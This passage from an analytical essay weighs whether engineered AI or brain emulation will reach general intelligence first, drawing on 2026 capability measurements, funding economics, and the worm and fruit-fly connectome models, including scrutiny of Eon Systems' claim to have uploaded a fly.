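Hanson's method also treats general AI as arriving when the typical subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers might instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills, which is much closer to what happened. Cardie's 20 per cent for language was the highest figure anyone gave for an unfinished subfield, and Kautz said in 2016 that progress on language had sped up noticeably in the last five years. Hanson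 added his last answer in September 2017, about three months after the Transformer paper came out.

### One model, many tasks

A large language model can translate a letter, write a computer program, answer a trivia question and attempt a mathematical proof with the same weights. The user only changes the prompt. In 2010, each task would have needed its own program and probably its own team.

A single model with so many abilities is much stronger evidence of progress towards general AI than another narrow success would be. In the invented example about translation, suppose that such a model has a 50 per cent chance of appearing if engineered AI is on a direct path to general AI, and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. Its appearance then raises the odds of a direct path from 1:4 to 10:4, which is a rise in probability from 20 to 71 per cent.

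Developers didn't build general models by joining narrow systems together, and most of those systems didn't lead towards general AI, but a few of their techniques carried over. Speech recognisers were already predicting the next word in the 1970s, as language models do now. The trial-and-error learning behind AlphaZero now helps to train language models on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. But Deep Blue's handcrafted features and most of Watson's scoring programs contributed little to later systems.

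### How general are the models of 2026?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They then fit a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 64-hour task.

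*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that someone can leave it alone for two working days.

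The tasks also suit the models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports success on very large software projects, but these were projects whose results are easy to check. A model can run a program and try again if it crashes, but it can't test legal advice that way.

ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is further from ordinary software work. It puts a model in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored under 1 per cent at the test's release. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the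 fair comparison between models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is general AI.

Both scores are far from what AlphaZero could do, because it needed the rules and millions of practice games. But the difference between the two scores shows that a model's performance can depend partly on the software around it.

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. The top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. The index is useful for judging whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but no score on it corresponds to human-level ability, and it can't measure skills that the tests leave out.

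AI models used to be obviously weak at common sense. SimpleBench tests this with trick questions about everyday situations, such as how many ice cubes will be left in a frying pan after three minutes. According to *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (2026), good secondary-school students score about 75 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored about half that even though it could do graduate-level maths. By March 2026, the first models had roughly reached human level. Some of the methods behind the improvement, such as generating several answers and taking a vote, are expensive, so the models may not be able to use them continuously.

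Evidence from real jobs is harder to collect. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. He admits he offers almost no data, and many of his former colleagues disagreed. His estimate also still includes ten people, so it doesn't imply that AI could run the council on its own.

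Whether this amounts to general AI depends on the definition. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The post argues that models are already "smart" enough in one sense, but get confused, lack initiative and make things up. That seems about right, since the models of 2026 can do a large share of the separate tasks in office work, but people still have to coordinate those tasks.

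### The case against language models

The magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that Yann LeCun, who trained the network that read postcodes, still doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level intelligence. His main reason is that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in some 100 trillion bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours, about as much data as developers use to train a large language model on text.

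LeCun has underestimated what models can learn from text. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a far more advanced language model wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Models soon answered questions like that correctly. But answering questions about objects is easier than handling them, and robots still can't do most housework reliably. This seems to fit Moravec's observation that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning.

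Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was general AI. The ARC-AGI-3 result counts against the strongest version of his view, because the games were meant to be unfamiliar. The models' tendency to invent facts supports a weaker version. Critics also object that few researchers have checked whether the tests they give to language models predict performance elsewhere, as psychologists do before relying on a test for people.

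*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reproduces a debate in which the economist Daron Acemoglu raises a different objection. He says people are confusing intelligence with the autonomous pursuit of goals, which even plants and insects manage. He thinks intelligence is general-purpose and well adapted to its environment, and that AI companies may be building a distorted version of it. This is a good objection to anyone impressed only by a model's independence, but it doesn't explain away the range of things the models can do.

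Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reviews recent signs of acceleration, including day-long software tasks and mathematical discoveries, and finds them less decisive than they first appear. Caution about what the models can do now is reasonable, but predictions of slow progress have done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

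The critics of language models propose other kinds of engineered AI, not brain scanning. LeCun wants to train a different kind of artificial network on video and other data from the physical world, and Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit rules and symbols. If language models stall, emulation will have more time to develop, but it will also have to compete with these newer approaches.

### A poor argument with a better conclusion

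In 2010, machines' ability to play chess and trade shares was a poor reason to conclude that general AI was coming. The conclusion that engineered AI would become general now has much better support, but from systems that didn't exist then.

Aaronson's change of mind shows how hard this was to foresee. In *On being wrong about AI*, he notes that most AI experts didn't predict what happened, and that one of the few who did, Ray Kurzweil, made other forecasts so precise that they seemed absurd. Even with hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle he should have used to predict it. He came close in 2011, when he suggested that language was hard for machines because they lacked computing power, but that didn't establish how much power would be enough, or that a single program would learn so many things with it.

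Tyler did have a principle, compression, but the critic who called translation weak evidence saw no reason to expect that scaling up a dumb compressor would produce an intelligent one. The doubt was sensible because compressors at the time barely used grammar. Language models have since done roughly what the critic doubted, but their success doesn't strengthen the evidence from the machine intelligence that existed when Tyler wrote.

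By September 2026, Aaronson thought the singularity had already started but was very unevenly distributed. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, although he still unloads the dishwasher. He was reacting mainly to AI's recent results in mathematics, including OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematical proof is a narrow achievement in itself, but this time it came from the same general approach that produces translations and computer programs.

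Hanson has been harder to impress with demonstrations. After publishing his book about emulations in 2016, he wrote that he remembered earlier AI demos that had been just as impressive for their time. He later gave the book an 80 per cent chance of being a useful guide to the future. He has since compared language models and human brains with old software on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, where he also considered what it would take for AI to significantly affect the economy.

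The economy is a good place to look for progress, because a model can pass many tests without changing how anyone works. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work. However, Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400 per cent. That rate can't last, but it does mean that customers are finding uses for the models. The full economic effect may take many years to appear, but Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries assumed that AI would keep progressing at its old pace. It hasn't, so his estimate is no longer a good reason to expect brain emulation first.

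## Do the choices of engineers and investors show which route is better?

Engineered AI is ahead partly because so many people have worked on it. According to the argument from practical engineering, this is evidence against brain scanning, because engineers and investors look for promising methods and mostly didn't choose this one. But some large funders did pay for brain simulations, and the others may have stayed away for reasons that have little to do with whether emulation would work.

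### Was emulation ignored?

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss university, using one of IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers. Markram (2006) wrote that he wanted to simulate mammals' brains in accurate biological detail and eventually study how intelligence emerges. He thought the chess computer Deep Blue had only "linear intelligence", because it followed many if–then rules, and he hoped a detailed brain model would produce a different kind. He expected a cellular model of a whole brain to take about another decade.

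Markram's team recorded from thousands of neurons in slices of young rats' brains and worked out the typical shape and electrical behaviour of each type. Their software then filled a virtual block of tissue with neurons of those types and found the places where their branches touched. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, a piece of brain the size of a pinhead has roughly a billion of these contacts, and the software uses biological rules to select about 40 million of them as sites for synapses. The resulting wiring is plausible, but it wasn't copied from a scan of any particular animal's brain.

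The Swiss government paid about $22 million a year for the Blue Brain Project, which ended in 2024. By its own count, the project produced around 300 papers and 18 million lines of code. Its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that its models of mouse tissue represent average brains, not exact copies of a specific one. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports that Markram's eventual goal was a software replica of the human brain, but the project's FAQ later said that simulating the human brain was not its goal.

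Markram took that ambition to the European Union, which launched the Human Brain Project in 2013. He said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within ten years. The EU and other funders promised €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. (The European Commission's review panel counts the whole €607 million as EU money.)

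In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the project's executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter protesting that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. The board replaced the committee in 2015, and in 2016 the project moved its resources away from brain simulation.

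The Human Brain Project never simulated a whole human brain, but its scientists produced a detailed atlas of the brain, personalised models that surgeons are testing in patients with epilepsy, and EBRAINS, a platform for sharing data and running simulations. In *Human Brain Project*, the Commission's ten-year assessment, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) describe the objective as building research infrastructure and judge the project a success. Their description is reasonable for the later years but omits the goal that made the project famous. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told *Nature*, in an article republished by *Scientific American*, that the project might not have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

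In 2009, a separate group at IBM, led by Dharmendra Modha, produced the cat-scale simulation that The New Atlantis criticised. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* explains that Modha's neurons had a cell body and simplified spikes, but none of the branches and ion channels in Markram's. Neither model had senses or muscles, and their activity looked more like sleep or epilepsy than the behaviour of a cat. Markram called Modha's paper a "hoax", but it won a prize for high-performance computing, which better describes what the group had achieved. Modha's group later designed computer chips loosely based on the brain, so its work mostly belongs with engineered AI.

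Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues say in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that even a minimal emulation needs nearly all of the brain's neurons, a variety of cell types, and wiring based on an accurate connectome. Blue Brain and the early Human Brain Project aimed for similar biological detail but planned to infer most of the wiring. IBM's simulations weren't close to meeting these requirements. So some people did pursue the idea of building a brain in a computer, but none of these projects tried the plan that Tyler attacks, which is to scan an individual brain and run the copy.

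The disappointing results are therefore weak evidence about scanning. The opinions of scientists who doubted the Human Brain Project are better evidence than those of chess programmers, because these scientists had considered what it would take to simulate a brain. Many of them thought the aim was far-fetched, but they were judging a plan to simulate a human brain within ten years from very sparse data. Someone could reject that plan and still think that a scan would eventually work.

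### People and money today

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are working directly on brain emulation. Even counting people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, they doubt the total is above 5,000.

Annual spending on brain emulation is probably in the tens of millions of dollars. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) assumes employment costs of $150,000 a person when he budgets for mapping a brain. At that rate, 500 people would cost $75 million a year. This leaves out equipment, but 500 is an upper limit on staffing. By Schons's estimate, basic neuroscience as a whole received about $8 billion over the past ten years. Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

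Spending on AI is much larger. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. Their combined capital spending would average more than $75 million an hour.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in scientific effort, because most of the $725 billion pays for chips and buildings, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. But the gap would still be large after any reasonable adjustment. Investors have clearly chosen engineered AI, but whether their choice shows that it is the better route depends on their reasons.

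### A prize that comes only at the end

A company can sell a new speech recogniser as soon as it makes fewer mistakes than the old one, even if it can't understand every accent or follow every conversation in a noisy pub. The company can then spend some of the income on the next improvement. Chess programs also improved in small steps, and their makers could measure each step by playing games.

A half-finished emulation may be worth very little. A model with the right wiring but the wrong rules for plasticity can't learn a job, and one with an excellent visual cortex but no working memory is no use to an employer either. The funder may therefore have to pay for decades of work before there is anything to sell.

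Suppose that a successful human emulation would be worth $1 trillion, that it has a 50 per cent chance of working, and that it would take 40 years. An investor who could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere should value it today at:

$1,000 billion × 0.5 ÷ 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ $11 billion

The chance of failure halves the value of the prize, and the 40-year wait divides it by about 45. A product certain to earn $1.1 billion a year starting next year would be worth the same to this investor.

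The $11 billion also has to cover the cost of the research. Spending $1 billion a year for 40 years has a present cost of about $9.8 billion, so the project would be only slightly profitable even if the funder kept the whole prize. If the funder kept a tenth of it, that share would be worth $1.1 billion, and the funder would lose about $8.7 billion.

Keeping even a tenth could be difficult. Patents usually last about 20 years, so those on today's scanning methods would expire long before anyone sold an emulation. Rivals could also learn from the funder's published results and hire its staff. Schons cites an estimate that the Human Genome Project brought the economy 140 times what it cost. Such estimates are often generous, because they credit a project with much of what an industry later did. Even if the number is right, no private investor could have collected that return, since the project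 gave its data away.

A government can wait longer for a return, and its citizens can benefit even if it doesn't own the result. With a discount rate of 3 per cent instead of 10, the same prize is worth about $153 billion today. This may help explain why public money paid for Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, while most private investors stayed away.

The calculation is too pessimistic if unfinished emulations are useful. Markram told Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain* that simplified brain models on chips could control robots, and would probably be far more capable than any existing AI. Schons thinks models could help researchers decide which neurons a treatment should target, and that even a fly's brain might contain efficient algorithms worth copying. These uses would bring in some of the income earlier. However, a robot maker can now train an artificial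 neural network instead, so unfinished emulations face competition too.

The numbers in this calculation are all invented, and someone who expects emulation in 15 years will get a much larger answer. But the calculation shows that investors could reasonably neglect a project with an even chance of success and an enormous payoff, so their neglect doesn't have to mean they think it would fail.

### What can we infer from neglect?

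Neglect is evidence that emulation has poor prospects only if it is more likely when the prospects are poor than when they are good. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In this example, the beliefs and the chances of neglect are again invented:

| Emulation's prospects | Belief before | Chance that investors neglect it | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40% | 95% | 50% |
| Good but distant | 40% | 90% | 47% |
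| Good and near | 20% | 10% | 3% |

The last column shows each belief multiplied by the chance of neglect, which gives 0.38, 0.36 and 0.02. These add up to 0.76, so the new belief that the prospects are poor is 0.38/0.76, or 50 per cent.

Engineers and investors have neglected brain emulation. This almost rules out the possibility that it is both good and near, because somebody would probably have noticed such a large and quick profit. But it barely helps to distinguish a poor prospect from a good but distant one. Those two possibilities started out equally likely, and a poor prospect is now only slightly more likely, because engineers and investors would be almost as likely to neglect a distant one.

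A defender of the argument could say that 90 per cent is too high. Governments have paid for research on fusion power since the 1950s, so some funders do support distant projects, and perhaps they would have put more money into a good but distant method of making intelligent machines. If the chance of neglect in the middle row is 30 per cent instead, the probability that emulation has poor prospects rises to 73 per cent. So the strength of the evidence depends largely on how well funders support distant projects, and on whether they looked at this one carefully.

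Engineers and investors have misjudged neural networks before. Interest fell sharply after Minsky and Papert analysed the limits of the perceptron in 1969, and the networks were unfashionable again in the early 2000s. Anyone who took this neglect as an expert verdict would have missed the method behind nearly all of today's AI. This one mistake doesn't show that neglected ideas are usually good, and most of them probably aren't.

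We should also avoid counting the same judgement many times. It would be impressive evidence against emulation if 1,000 investors had each studied it and turned it down, but if only ten did so and the other 990 followed them or had never heard of it, we have about ten independent opinions.

### Neglect also makes emulation late

A better argument for Tyler's side is that a project with few people and little money will usually be slow. So even if investors neglected emulation for silly reasons, their neglect makes it more likely that engineered AI will come first.

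Suppose emulating a human brain would take 100,000 years of one person's work. If the work could be divided perfectly, a field of 500 people would need 200 years and a field of 10,000 would need ten. In practice, some steps have to wait for others, but the larger field would still finish much sooner.

The existing projects are small. After a decade of work, OpenWorm, an attempt to simulate a millimetre-long worm, had about 125 contributors by Schons's count, while the Human Genome Project involved thousands of scientists. Steven Larson, a former leader of OpenWorm, has said the project depended on data from other scientists and had no say in what they collected next. A larger organisation could have made the measurements its modellers needed.

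The difference in funding can also sustain itself. Engineered AI earns money, which pays for better systems, which earn more. Emulation has no comparable income, so it depends on grants and on donors who don't mind waiting. Tyler writes that emulation "doesn't work" and so "has no applications", which makes it unlikely to attract funding. This has predicted private investment quite accurately, but using it to argue that emulation is infeasible would be circular, since no technology works before somebody has developed it.

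Brain emulation is likely to arrive late if engineers and investors keep neglecting it, but that could change. A convincing emulation of a small animal could attract investors quickly, and companies such as Eon Systems, which has worked on a model of a fly, are hoping for something like that. Neural networks went from an unfashionable specialism to the centre of a huge industry in less than 20 years.

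Emulation also benefits from investment made for other purposes. The chips that train language models can run brain models, and advances in image recognition help software trace neurons. Schons says that processing a scan of a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years in 2022, but would now take one or two. A count of 500 people leaves out everyone who made those chips and algorithms.

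More money might not have helped as much as Markram expected. In 2006 he thought a cellular model of a whole brain was about ten years away. In 2009 he said a human brain could be built in ten years, and Blue Brain's FAQ later said a well-funded project could produce a rough draft of one in about ten years. He could fairly reply that nobody ever paid for the full attempt, but Blue Brain ran for nearly 20 years and still had to infer most of the mouse's wiring. It lacked money, and it also lacked data that nobody yet knew how to collect at that scale.

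### Would anyone buy an emulation?

The trillion-dollar prize was an assumption, and Tyler would call it absurd. He thought the most likely funders, such as search companies, hedge funds and the US National Security Agency, wanted superhuman abilities rather than a human-sized mind.

Tyler was right about who would pay for AI. Google became one of the biggest spenders, and the founder of a Chinese hedge fund started DeepSeek. Tyler was only partly right about what they would want. Large language models contain far more knowledge than any one person, but companies sell them as assistants that answer letters and agents that write software, which are jobs for human-sized minds. A company can run thousands of copies of the same model at once, so it doesn't have to choose between one enormous mind and many useful workers.

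Tyler also predicted that the first powerful machine intelligences would complement people, because economic pressure would steer them away from competing with us directly. Language models help people with their work, but they also write text and code that companies used to pay people to write, so there is plenty of demand for machines with human skills.

Robin Hanson expects emulations to meet this demand. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagines employers copying a few hundred of the most productive people many times. Today each skilled worker has to be trained separately, so if it costs $500,000 to train one accountant, it costs $500 million to train 1,000. With emulations, an employer could train one and make 999 copies that already know the job. Most of them would do office work in a virtual world, which easily answers Tyler's objection that a scanned brain needs a body.

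The profits could be huge. Suppose that an hour of the accountant's work is worth $100, and the computer that runs the copy costs $40 an hour. A million copies working 2,000 hours a year would bring in $120 billion more than they cost to run. These profits wouldn't last if rivals could make equally good copies, because competition would push the price of an hour towards $40. Hanson expects this to happen, leaving emulations earning little more than they cost to run. Customers would then get most of the benefit, which is another reason for an investor to hesitate.

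Employers already hire people with other ambitions, like Tyler's robot that wants to leave its job cleaning toilets and become a television star. In Hanson's scenario, employers would choose whom to copy, so they could pick someone who liked the work and was happy to be copied. They would also know a good deal about how a new copy would behave, since it would start out like the others.

The law is a more serious problem. If an emulation is a person, owning one looks a lot like slavery, and a funder can't count on keeping the emulation's wages. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on computer systems that might have subjective experience. The respondents considered brain simulations the most likely kind to be capable of subjective experience in principle, although they expected machine learning systems to have it first. Many of them already took the subject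 seriously, so they may not represent experts in general. But if the public comes to share their view, an emulation would have a stronger claim to rights than most engineered AI and would be riskier to own.

Emulations would still have economic value if they had legal rights, just as employees do under employment law. An emulation with full rights could rent its own computer, sell its work and repay the cost of the scan. The funder would make less profit this way than by owning the emulation, and the arrangement might be harder to pitch to investors.

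Competition from engineered AI is the biggest threat to Hanson's case. If an AI system can do the accountant's work equally well for $5 an hour, nobody will pay $40 for the copy. In Hanson's scenario, employers are rich because emulations arrive before anything else can do the same work. The models of 2026 can already do many of the tasks in office work, so an investor should now expect a much smaller prize for a copied worker than Hanson did. If the prize falls from $1 trillion to $100 billion, the project in the earlier calculation is worth only $1.1 billion today, even if the chance that emulation will work hasn't changed.

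Some customers would still want an emulation because it was a copy of a particular person. A few thousand people have signed up with non-profit organisations that will freeze their bodies or brains after death, in the hope that somebody will revive them. That market is tiny compared with accountancy, but cheaper AI accountants won't reduce demand for these copies.

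## What has been scanned and run so far?

Scientists have mapped the entire nervous systems of a worm and a fly and run simplified models of both, but nobody has yet made a convincing emulation of even a small animal.

The table below shows how much of each animal's wiring and activity scientists have recorded. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who reviewed what was available in 2025:

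| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten maps, from different worms | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete female brain; complete male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |

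Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, so even researchers modelling the worm have to guess how some of its cells behave.

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the connectome of *C. elegans* in 1986, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. The project took 15 years. The team's computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the neurons by hand on printed images with coloured pens.

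The worm map combined images from five animals, including a larva and a male. This was reasonable because worms have very similar wiring, though some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms. A model built from the map therefore represents a typical worm rather than a particular one.

OpenWorm began in 2011, 25 years after the worm's nervous system was mapped. Its contributors wanted to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its crawling body. They checked the model's movements against videos of real worms and its neural activity against recordings. The simulated worm could crawl, but it couldn't follow a smell, find a comfortable temperature or learn.

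OpenWorm's modellers lacked most of the measurements they needed. Scientists had recorded the electrical behaviour of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other animals. Their model also sent signals from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm couldn't sense food and steer towards it, however accurate its wiring was.

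The wiring also turned out to be an incomplete guide to how signals travel. In 2023 a team used light to switch on individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, signals often spread in ways the connectome didn't predict. One reason is that neurons release neuropeptides, chemicals that can reach cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm makes over 300 kinds, about as many as it has neurons. This makes it harder to run a brain from its wiring alone, but it is less of a problem for emulation in general, because modellers can add these signals once somebody has measured them.

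BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, does have sensory feedback. The simulated worm's neurons respond to its surroundings and drive its muscles, and each movement changes what it senses next. It moves in a realistic zigzag, a clear advance on OpenWorm. But zigzagging tests only a small part of what a real worm's nervous system does. A real worm also remembers which smells came with food, searches a widening area when its food disappears, and sleeps.

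Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neurons from 284 worms. The networks could accurately predict the neurons' activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. They are simulations, not emulations, and have no senses or body.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In 2024, the FlyWire project published the first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, mapped from a single female. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the proofreading took 33 person-years.

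Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the neuron's voltage in millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and t is the time in milliseconds. Without any input, v drifts back to −52. If v reaches −45, the neuron fires. Its voltage then returns to −52, and after a short delay it changes g in each neuron it connects to:

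change in g = ±0.275 × number of synapses

The sign is positive if the neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. The modellers assigned each sign based on a software estimate of the neuron's neurotransmitter.

Suppose a neuron fires once and has 100 synapses onto a resting neighbour. This adds 27.5 to the neighbour's g, which raises its voltage by at most about 4.3 millivolts. The neighbour needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so it doesn't. Two such neurons firing together would raise the voltage by 8.7 millivolts, which is enough to make the neighbour fire.

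The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter. The team took the other numbers from earlier studies of flies, and chose this one to give a sensible response to sugar. Making it 30 per cent larger or smaller reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. Having a single free parameter is a strength, because nobody can fit a model to dozens of experimental results by adjusting one number.

The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neuropeptides, learning, and internal states such as hunger. No neuron fires until something excites it. The model has just enough neurons to meet Zanichelli's 90 per cent threshold for a whole brain, but it lacks the variety of cell types that even a minimal emulation needs. A single processor thread takes about five minutes to simulate one second of the fly's response to sugar.

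### What does 95 per cent accuracy mean?

A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Shiu and colleagues used the model to predict which neurons control this movement. They activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and noted whether a motor neuron that lifts the base of the proboscis fired. They then bred flies in which red light switched on the same types of neuron, and watched whether the flies lifted it.

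| | Real flies lifted it | Real flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that they would | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that they wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which is probably the source of the figure in later publicity. Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, said in a post that Human Progress reprinted that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". Futurism repeated the figure as the model's accuracy in predicting the behaviour of a simulated fly, but the 2024 model did not include a body.

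The 95 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because most types of neuron don't move the proboscis and answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model found 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with only one false alarm, which is a better measure. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

These figures mostly measure whether the model can predict which neurons affect a simple response. None of them measures how closely a simulated fly behaves like a real one over a minute or a day. The team warns that even the firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

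The best evidence for the model comes from its surprising predictions. Earlier work suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. When the team switched these neurons on in real flies, the flies were less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water. The model also correctly predicted that Ir94e neurons wouldn't stop flies from responding to strong sugar water, whereas bitter-sensing neurons would.

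Another test involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. Both connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that the neuron would respond strongly only to the group with 103 synapses, and recordings from real flies matched the prediction. A person looking at the wiring might have expected both groups to activate it.

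These results depended on the fly's actual wiring. With the correct connections, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the motor neuron fire in every simulation. When the team shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations.

The model failed to predict that a type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis. Phantom probably works by silencing another neuron that would otherwise hold the response back, but in the model that other neuron is already silent, so Phantom has no effect. The model was also wrong about Usnea, a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. So for feeding and grooming, wiring and a crude neuron model can predict a lot, but some of the missing biology clearly matters.

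### Did Eon upload a fly?

Philip Shiu now works at Eon, a San Francisco start-up that hopes eventually to emulate a human brain. He also co-wrote the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so it isn't an independent assessment of his work. In March 2026 Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." According to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), he claimed 91 per cent behavioural accuracy, the same figure Shiu's team had reported for the model without a body.

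Eon's video shows a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days after Andregg's announcement, explains how it works. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body, which has 87 joints. The program repeats four steps:

1. When the body touches something, such as sugar or virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
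2. The brain model calculates how the other neurons respond.
3. The program reads a few of the brain's output neurons and turns their activity into commands, such as to turn, walk forward or groom.
4. Separate controllers move the joints for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain model therefore has some influence over what the fly does, but controllers that the developers trained to imitate real flies determine how its six legs move. Eon compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from the positions of the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is a sensible way to make a demonstration, but an emulation of a fly should also copy the machinery that turns the brain's signals into movement.

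A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and Eon uses only a handful of them. The team also set by hand how much the simulated fly turns in response to a given neuron's activity. They added a model of the fly's visual system, but they call its activity "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on the simulated fly's behavior.

Wissner-Gross described the video differently. Futurism quotes him as saying it showed "a copy of a biological brain" and not "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". The walking controllers learned by imitation, which needn't involve reinforcement learning, but they do mimic biology. He credits the copied brain with movements it didn't produce.

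Outsiders couldn't check the new part of the work at first. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had published the code for its brain model, which was based on the 2024 study, but not the code that connected it to the body. Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, told The Verge that Eon's blog post wasn't enough to support its claims. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist and co-author of the 2024 study, said he would have expected a detailed account of the whole method.

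*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks for evidence that the copied brain's internal activity matched a real fly's. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, and a patch of activity moves round it as the fly turns. A good emulation should reproduce this. The article also asks how the brain could control the body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Even supporters of emulation objected to the announcement. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns against "Science by Press Release" and calls for agreed definitions and tests.

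Eon Systems acknowledges most of these limitations. Its technical post fairly describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration, not as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour. The project joined a brain model to a body in a loop, which gives researchers a way to test better models. It didn't show that the brain model was more accurate than it had been in 2024, and the post doesn't compare the simulated fly's behaviour with that of real flies.

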